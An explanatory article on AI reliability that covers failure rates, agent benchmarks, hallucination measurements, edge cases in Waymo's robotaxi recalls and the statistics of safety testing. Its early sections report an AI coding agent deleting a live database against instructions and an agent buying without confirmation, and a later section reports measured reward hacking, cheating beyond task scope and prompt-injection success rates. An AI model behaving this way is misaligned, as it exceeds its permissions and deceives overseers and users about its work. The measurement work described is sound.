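# Can AI systems be made flawless? Failure rates, rare cases and learning from failure

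## What would a flawless AI system be, and how far are present systems from it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive taxis, answer medical and legal questions, write software and carry out tasks in other programs. Most of them learn their behaviour from large amounts of data, so no engineer has specified in advance what they will do in each situation. They make mistakes, some of them harmful. A common view is that an AI system used where errors cause serious harm will always have some way to fail, that rare situations will prevent testers from showing otherwise, and that the system will improve only by failing many times. Most of the terms needed to judge this view come from reliability engineering, which studies how often machines fail and why.

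### Failures and how to count them

A system fails when it does not do what it was supposed to do, so the same behaviour can be a failure under one requirement and a success under another. A chatbot that declines to answer a question has failed if its job was to answer everything, but not if its job was to avoid false statements. Other cases are less debatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both were AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs.

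The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, and the exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. If a self-driving car needs rescuing three times in 60,000 miles, the exposure is 60,000 miles and the failure rate is one per 20,000 miles. The unit matters as much as the number because it affects how dependable a system sounds. For a service that handles 1,000 requests an hour, one failure per million requests is about one every 1,000 hours, or roughly every six weeks.

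Engineers often express reliability in "nines". Three nines means a 99.9% success rate, or one failure in 1,000 attempts, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten.

A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill, injure or do other serious harm, as with the software that controls a car's brakes. Designers of such systems state an operating domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work. For a robotaxi, this might be the mapped streets of one city, at moderate speeds and without snow. A company can lower its failure rate by shrinking the operating domain without changing the car. This is one reason a failure rate means little unless the operating domain is stated with it.

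Residual risk is the risk that remains after designers and operators have taken all their safety measures. A robotaxi company may add a second set of sensors, a speed limit and a remote operator, but a child may still run out from behind a parked van too late for any car to stop. That possibility is part of the residual risk.

### Never failing, proven never to fail, and failing rarely enough

People arguing about flawless AI tend to confuse three claims: that a system never fails, that someone has shown it never fails, and that it fails rarely enough for people to accept it. Each needs different evidence, and none is just a stronger or weaker version of another.

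The claim that a system never fails covers every occasion in its operating domain, including all future ones. This claim is true of some programs. A program that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255 has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all in a moment. Leaving aside hardware faults, such a program can be flawless, and its developers can show that it is.

The same method is hopeless for a language model, an AI system that produces text. If the model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10<sup>500</sup> different inputs of just 100 pieces, and testers can only ever try a tiny fraction of them. A system could in principle be free of failures even if nobody can show it. A long record without failures supports a claim about the failure rate, but it does not establish that the system never fails. How strong the claim can be depends on how much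 use or testing the record covers.

To claim that a system fails rarely enough, people have to measure how often it fails and judge whether that is acceptable, given how bad the failures are, who suffers them and what people would use instead. A system can meet this standard despite known failures, even fatal ones. A single crash disproves the claim that a car never fails, but deciding whether the car is acceptable requires comparing its failure rate with a limit.

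### What safety-critical fields require

Engineers in safety-critical fields choose a tolerable failure rate above zero, set it lower where the possible harm is greater, and then try to show that a design meets it.

The best-known figure comes from aviation, where, as Rabanser and colleagues note, the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. "Catastrophic" normally means the loss of the aircraft or many deaths. The target applies to each separate way in which an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically, and guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains its origin. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and the regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They assumed, arbitrarily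 by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them, giving each one per billion hours. The limit for "hazardous" conditions, the next category down, is one per ten million hours, and for "major" conditions, the category below that, it is one per 100,000.

The most famous number in safety engineering was therefore derived by dividing the existing fleet's record by a convenient round figure. It has still given designers a definite target.

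Industrial plants use a different scheme. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown controls, has four "safety integrity levels". At the strictest level, a system that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. A system that acts only occasionally, when something else has gone wrong, must fail fewer than one in 10,000 times it is needed. The standard doesn't require perfection, and it limits how close to perfection a manufacturer can claim to be. Nobody may claim a rate below one dangerous failure per billion hours, or below one failure per 100,000 times it is needed, for a single safety system.

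The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains no such numbers. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and ensure that the residual risk, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and tools for decisions about jobs or credit. Like aviation rules, the Act assumes that some risk will remain, but it does not specify how much is acceptable. Two providers with similar products could therefore reach different verdicts, and a regulator who disagreed with one of them could not cite a figure in the Act.

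Even if AI systems will always have some way to fail, that would not by itself rule them out of safety-critical work, since aircraft can fail too. Deciding what failure rate to demand is harder, and an important difference is that people use AI more often than aircraft. At one failure per million requests, a service that answers a billion requests a day fails 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year.

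| Reliability | Failures per million requests | Failures per day at a billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Two nines (99%) | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Three nines (99.9%) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Six nines (99.9999%) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Nine nines (99.9999999%) | 0.001 | 1 |

Whether 1,000 failures a day is tolerable depends on how serious they are, since a wrong drug dose matters far more than a misspelt name, and on whether anyone checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, yet unacceptable when it works alone. They attribute the wide use of AI coding assistants partly to this human review. Agents that work alone may also take dozens of actions to complete a single task, any of which can go wrong.

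### How dependably agents work

For language models and agents, most available figures come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Their failure rates are measured in percent, while aviation's are measured in parts per billion. The two are not directly comparable, because benchmark designers deliberately choose hard tasks and most benchmark failures hurt nobody. But benchmark results also tend to include only how often a model succeeds, which leaves out much of what an airline or a hospital would want to know.

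Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tried to measure the rest. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service and changes bookings or issues refunds for simulated airline customers. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. On the cleaned set, the models were more accurate and their confidence matched their results better, since a faulty key causes confident right answers to be scored as wrong.

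The team ran each task five times under identical conditions. It also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agent's tools break down with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. After each task the agent had to rate its own confidence, and a separate language model looked for broken rules. From all this the team computed twelve measures in four groups:

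- Consistency: whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness: how much accuracy survives tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the breach is.

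The team's measure of consistent outcomes separates reliability from ability. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in five runs out of five gets the top score of 1, and so does an agent that fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The measure deliberately rewards consistent failure, because users can plan more easily around a tool that never manages a certain task than around one that sometimes does.

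The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a minor breach counts as 0.25 and a grave one as 1. An agent that commits a grave breach in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor breach in 4%. Because averages can hide rare disasters in this way, the team left safety out of its overall reliability score, which is the mean of the other three groups.

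Over 24 months of model releases, that overall score rose only slightly while accuracy climbed much faster. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The details were uneven:

- Outcome consistency stayed low in all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency.
- Most models coped well with broken tools, yet many stumbled when someone merely reworded the request.
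- Stated confidence came to match actual success rates noticeably better. On GAIA, however, it did not get better at telling which particular tasks would fail, and in some of the newest models it got worse.
- The newest models broke rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained their most frequent violation.

The study covers only two benchmarks, one with 26 tasks, and uses a single software setup for each. A language model, which makes errors of its own, graded safety. The consistency formula may also explain part of the flat trend. When an agent's success on a task rises from 10% of runs to 50%, its consistency score on that task falls from 0.64 to zero, so a model that is improving on a hard benchmark can look less reliable. The team describes its choice and weighting of measures as subjective. The slow improvement in the overall score is therefore only a rough estimate. The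 finding that able models often fail tasks they have just solved does not depend on the weighting, and it matters more to anyone thinking of leaving an agent unsupervised.

The newest models in the study, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had successors. OpenAI reported in November that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions in a data-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, this would correspond to a success rate of about 91% on a single attempt. If instead the model always fails on the same questions, its single-attempt rate could be as low as 62.5%. The two cases call for different precautions, because in the first the model is usually right but can fail on any question, while in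 the second it fails consistently on particular ones.

### Guessing when the answer is not known

A language model that does not know a fact can decline to answer, or it can guess. A plausible but false guess is called a hallucination. One of the most detailed public comparisons of models is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it declined to answer or answered only in part.

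In the autumn of 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of all questions right. Each model also has a published net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so out of 100 questions it got 68 right and about 22 wrong, and left about 10 unanswered or half answered. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32 questions it didn't get right, was therefore roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which works out to about 59 right and 5 wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 thus got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

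The pattern holds when systems are compared on general ability. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra at 57 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, and Gemini 4 Argon at 50. Yet Argon guessed on 4% of the questions it could not answer, and Astra on 51%. Astra scored higher overall even though the index gives a 5% weight to not hallucinating.

A new model that is more capable than its predecessor may guess either more or less. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported in April that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the earlier version of the test, but a hallucination rate of 86%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36%. In July Claude Opus 5 took the lead on the Intelligence Index, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable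 5*. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate for OpenAI's models had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm has replaced many of the questions since the spring, so the spring and autumn figures are not strictly comparable. How readily a model abstains seems to depend largely on how its developer trains it.

A hallucination rate also means very little without its denominator. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, and Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the page that the figure changed to 2% within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate. Neither figure contradicts the 51% from Artificial Analysis, because a rate calculated only over hard questions the model could not answer will be far higher than one calculated over everything the model says. A hospital choosing a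 model would need to know the rate on its own questions.

### Cheating by agents

An agent can also fail while appearing to succeed. In reward hacking, an AI system exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer key. The security company Gray Swan (2026), founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a self-funded public tracker of such behaviour on December 1, 2026. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic each cheated in fewer than 10% of cases.

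Failure rates vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that, across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating at 0.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The order changes with the kind of failure, so these systems can't be ranked on a single measure of reliability. Two other Google models did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

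Gray Swan recommends a cheating rate very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 such opportunities a day would cheat about once every 30 hours.

The figure may also not carry over to ordinary work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warned users of the same model about reward hacking, and found it good at producing what an automated grader would like even when the user wanted something else. This is one critic's impression, not a measurement, but the measurements also disagree. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its own test in October. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored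 11% on it, nearly three times Gray Swan's figure. That was still the best result, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Grok scored 78%. In both tests, some models cheated many times more often than others, but neither test gives a rate for ordinary use.

AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the rates of cheating it measures in its own evaluations as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that searches the records may miss instances. It defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules expressly prohibit. Every leading model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at some point. According to The Decoder, the institute also warned that the consequences could grow as models become more capable even if the rate stays constant, since a more capable model may find ways of cheating that do more harm and are harder to detect. The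 tolerable rate would then have to fall with each generation of models, just as aviation sets lower limits on the rate of more severe failures.

More capable AI systems can still make simple errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) described the performance of leading systems as "jagged" because the same models that answered expert questions in mathematics and science had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic mistakes in a long task. The next model may not have these particular weaknesses, but testers cannot assume that a system that solves hard problems will manage easy ones, so they have to look for the situations in which it fails.

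## Why do unfamiliar situations keep turning up?

An edge case is a situation that is rare in, or missing from, the data that developers used to train and test a system. Each one may be so improbable that a developer could reasonably ignore it, but there are so many that together they are common enough to matter. Engineers call this the long tail, because a graph that ranks situations from most to least common has a few tall bars on the left and then a long stretch of short ones.

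Self-driving cars provide some of the best public evidence about the long tail of rare situations. They drive on public roads, thousands of them run the same software, and their makers have to report safety defects to regulators.

### Kinds of edge case

Phil Koopman has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes several ways in which training data can fail to cover a situation:

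- **A gap between familiar conditions.** A car trained on dry roads and on wet roads comes to a damp one, after the rain has stopped but before the surface has dried. The software may treat the road as fully dry or fully wet when it needs a response somewhere in between.
- **An outlier.** A frozen or flooded road is unlike anything in the data, so the software has nothing to extrapolate from.
- **A rare but legitimate event.** Dry roads are occasionally slippery because someone has spilled oil or sand. The developers collected data in the right conditions, but not enough of it to include this. Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly contain no jackpot, although the jackpot is the most important outcome. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile.
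- **A new combination of familiar things.** Any serious training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow". The objects are the same in both scenes, and the main difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

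Combinations are the hardest to cover because there are so many. A system that could recognise 1,000 kinds of object and condition would face about 166 million sets of three. Most of these require no special behaviour, but nobody can check them all to find the ones that do.

Under Koopman's definition, whether something is an edge case depends on the training data, not on how common it is in the world. High-visibility vests are an edge case for a car if its developers kept it away from construction zones during training. Koopman's team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included no rain or roadworks. So when a company calls a failure an "edge case", that doesn't show the company was unlucky.

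Koopman argues that, unless equipment is defective, every mistake by a self-driving car is by definition an edge case. This seems too broad, because calling a mistake an edge case would then no longer help to explain why it happened. Some failures also begin with a change in the software, when the road is the same as before.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Developers can estimate how often a system will meet situations that they have never recorded. The method comes from Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It starts by sorting all the cases observed so far into types and counting the types that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then:

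P(next case is of a new type) ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

Here *n*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *N* is the number of cases observed. Suppose a fleet of cars has logged a million encounters with other road users, and 2,000 types of encounter appear in the log only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 2,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.2%. If the fleet has 100,000 encounters a day, about 200 of them will at first be of types not in the log.

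This works because any of the million encounters was equally likely to come last, provided that encounters are independent and their mix does not change. The last one would have been new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of exactly 2,000 encounters. Its chance of being new was therefore 2,000 in a million, and the next encounter has almost the same chance. The size of the log is a poor guide to how complete it is. If a large share of the entries are one-offs, many types have yet to appear.

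The estimate depends on how finely the developers sort their cases. For example, they could count "pedestrian carrying a mirror" as its own type or include it under "pedestrian". The estimate also differs from a failure rate, because a good system handles many new situations correctly and can fail in familiar ones. It does not measure how harmful the unseen situations are.

### Why each nine can cost more than the last

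The chance of meeting something new falls as data accumulate, but how quickly it falls depends on the tail of rare situations. Suppose a simplified system fails only in types of situation missing from its data. If there were just 1,000 types, all equally common, the chance that any given type was still missing after *N* cases would be 0.999 to the power *N*. That chance falls by a factor of ten with every 2,300 cases or so, so each additional nine of reliability would take as much new data as the one before.

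Suppose that the frequencies have a long tail and fall with the square of a type's rank, so that the tenth most common type is a hundredth as common as the first. Developers with *N* cases will typically have seen the types that occur more often than about once in *N* cases. If they collect 100 times as much data, they can find types that are 100 times rarer, but the square means that their list grows only ten times longer. The combined frequency of all the types missing from the list is inversely proportional to the list's length, so it falls by a factor of ten, which means that one more nine takes 100 times as much data.

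This is an example of a power law, in which the error rate is proportional to *D*<sup>−α</sup>, where *D* is the amount of data and α is a constant. Cutting errors by a factor of ten requires 10<sup>1/α</sup> times as much data. That is 100 times as much in the example, where α is 0.5, and ten billion times as much if α is 0.1. The errors of machine-learning systems often follow power laws over a wide range, with exponents that differ from task to task. The table shows what the two exponents would mean for a system that reached 99% reliability with a million training examples.

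| Reliability | Examples needed if α = 0.5 | Examples needed if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 million | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 100 million | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 99.99% | 10 billion | 10<sup>26</sup> |

Even under the milder exponent, self-driving cars would need to cover a very large distance. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation of the robotaxi company Waymo. It noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about two million a week. At that pace, reaching 100 times the July total would take about 95 years.

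These figures apply when developers improve a system only by collecting more of the same data. Developers can also simulate rare events, search their logs for unusual moments and discard the uneventful miles, adopt a better learning method, or shrink the operating domain. Each of these can reduce the data needed to reach a given failure rate, so another nine of reliability need not take 100 times as much.

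Data also become outdated as the world changes. Koopman lists local conditions that a driver has to understand, including chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, detours around bridge repairs, road closures for races, Halloween, and the confusion outside schools on the first day of term. Some of these change every year. If one encounter in 1,000 involves something that has changed since the developers collected their data, and the system fails in all such encounters, its reliability cannot exceed 99.9%, however much old data it has. Companies also introduce changes when they enter new cities, drive on new kinds of road or rewrite their software.

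### Waymo's school-bus failures

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi operator in the United States. When it "recalls" its cars, it files a formal report with NHTSA and usually updates the software remotely, so the cars stay in service. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars over 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. A 2024 recall followed two minor collisions caused by software that could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. Waymo issued five more recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

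| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy at the time of the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped for school buses, then drove on too early | Software update, already installed |
| 26E026, April 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop | Temporary limits on where and when cars drive |
| 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Software update and changes in operations |
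| 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered and stayed in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| 26E087, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars mishandled officers' hand signals at intersections | Software update, already installed |

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its folding stop sign, other drivers generally have to stop and wait. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened its investigation the next month. By then the Austin school district in Texas, which has cameras on its buses, had begun collecting its own cases. It had documented 19 by early December, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the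 road.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that moved cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with this behaviour. The cars had encountered school buses before, but the change to the prediction software interacted with the older feature and caused the failure.

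Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed a fix that made its cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of the way. The Austin school district counted five more violations in the two weeks after November 5, though some of those cars may not yet have had the update. The violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12 happened after the installation was finished and brought the district's total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

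The district also tried to help by lending Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers in early December. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The data could cover different buses and patterns of lights, but few of the streets, traffic and children that surround a bus on its route.

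At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car in the January 12 violation was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote human assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Fixing the software's tendency to clear the way would not have prevented this violation, even though it looks the same as the others on the bus's camera.

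Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on March 25, 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo installed it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo may have solved most of the problem, then, but much later than it first believed.

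### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Flooded roads, Koopman's example of an outlier, led to a recall in April 2026. On April 20, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. Its software detected water that might be impassable, but the car slowed down without stopping. Traffic Technology Today reported that another empty car had to be pulled out of high water on April 4.

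Waymo's first remedy was to use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where floods were likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This limited where and when the cars could drive but didn't make them better at dealing with floods. A permanent remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the report.

Freeways brought a longer series of failures. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that, shortly before, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana had called the Atlanta school-bus incident an "edge case" and said that on freeways "the edge cases are different". One of the company's engineering directors named construction and police activity as two of the differences.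 Both later caused trouble, so Waymo had foreseen these kinds of situation but was not ready for every form they took.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help the cars notice and respond to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. A passenger on one such ride that month told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that the car sped up as it approached the lights and signs, and that he and his fiancée thought they were going to die.

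Waymo took its cars off freeways again. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed the incidents to software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. The cars began to return to freeways on June 25.

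Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On November 6, Waymo changed its operating domain to reduce the cars' exposure to closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported that three days later, three more cars drove through stretches of freeway that road crews had marked off with cones.

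Police were the other source of trouble. On November 6, a Waymo came up behind the California Highway Patrol during a "traffic break", in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. The Waymo tried to get past. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says his own first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

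California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. It called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets, and its cars were still off the freeways on November 30, when Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) appeared.

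Freeway construction is common, but each site is slightly different. Waymo's cars rely partly on detailed maps made in advance, and a road crew can make a map wrong in minutes by moving some cones. Unlike human drivers, cars in a fleet run the same software, so several may misread the same row of cones, as seven did in the Bay Area on a single day. The 24 freeway incidents in the two recalls can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of closures that the cars handled correctly.

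The recall over hand signals concerns an unfamiliar combination of ordinary things. On May 8, 2026, an officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies, cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car needed to keep obeying the signal of an officer it could no longer see. On November 6, Waymo finished installing an update that improves how its cars respond to such commands, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

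### Human drivers and unfamiliar situations

Human drivers also meet unfamiliar situations and often handle them badly. Five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin school bus on January 12 were ordinary passenger cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 such violations, compared with 24 for Waymo. Very few of Waymo's failures hurt anyone. The company reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or the closed-lane incidents, and its overall crash rate compares well with that of human drivers.

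An Austin police official, Travis Pickford, answered the point about numbers by noting that about 98% of people who received a school-bus violation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo kept receiving them. His comparison is weaker than it sounds because one person may meet only a few stopped buses in a semester, whereas Waymo's total covers a whole fleet. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses for both Waymo and human drivers.

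Koopman accepts that people have edge cases too, but he thinks they handle them better because they understand enough about the world to work out what an unfamiliar scene probably means. They can also notice that something is wrong and reduce the danger while they think, as Hogan did behind the patrol cars. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they weren't trained for. If he is right, the number of unfamiliar situations matters less than what a car does by default when it meets one. The evidence from Waymo is mixed. The car on April 20 detected the flood and drove on, while the car on January 12 stopped and requested help.

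Koopman also objects to judging these events by their results, because "getting lucky doesn't scale". Engineers call them near misses, meaning that they could have caused harm but did not. If one closed-lane incident in 100 led to an injury, there would still be an almost 79% chance of seeing no injuries in 24 incidents. The lack of injuries on freeways therefore does not rule out a serious risk to road workers, especially as the fleet grows. There has been an injury near a school, however. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation.

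In Koopman's view, developers need to find enough edge cases for people to accept the risk from the rest. He expects this to take at least another decade, if it is possible at all, though that is one expert's judgement.

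## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

Developers who cannot list every edge case can still count how often their system fails. If it never fails during testing, its failure rate is probably low, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on that rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A bad system may pass by luck, and testers usually want the chance of that to be no more than 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives:

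*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system handles 1,000 test requests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about three per 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, testers need about three million requests without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure per million.

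The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a perfect test record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, testers also need some estimate of how likely the various failure rates were before the test began.

Failures during the test raise the limit to about 4.7/*n* after one failure, 6.3/*n* after two and 7.8/*n* after three. The rule applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, so a car that drives around one block 10,000 times has not completed 10,000 valid trials. The system must also stay the same throughout, and testers must notice every failure.

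### Software that must almost never fail

For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure. One unit would have to run for about 340,000 years, or 1,000 units for 340 years each.

Two papers published in 1993 made this problem well known among software engineers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a slightly different requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met it would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years for a single failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

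Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli explain that a program is either right or wrong for each input, but the outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order, so the failures are unpredictable too.

Developers also fix the bugs they find, so the failure rate falls during testing and can be extrapolated to the target. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first fix and the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug was rarer than the one before, and the 23rd would cause a failure only about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the figure ranged from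 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend held perfectly.

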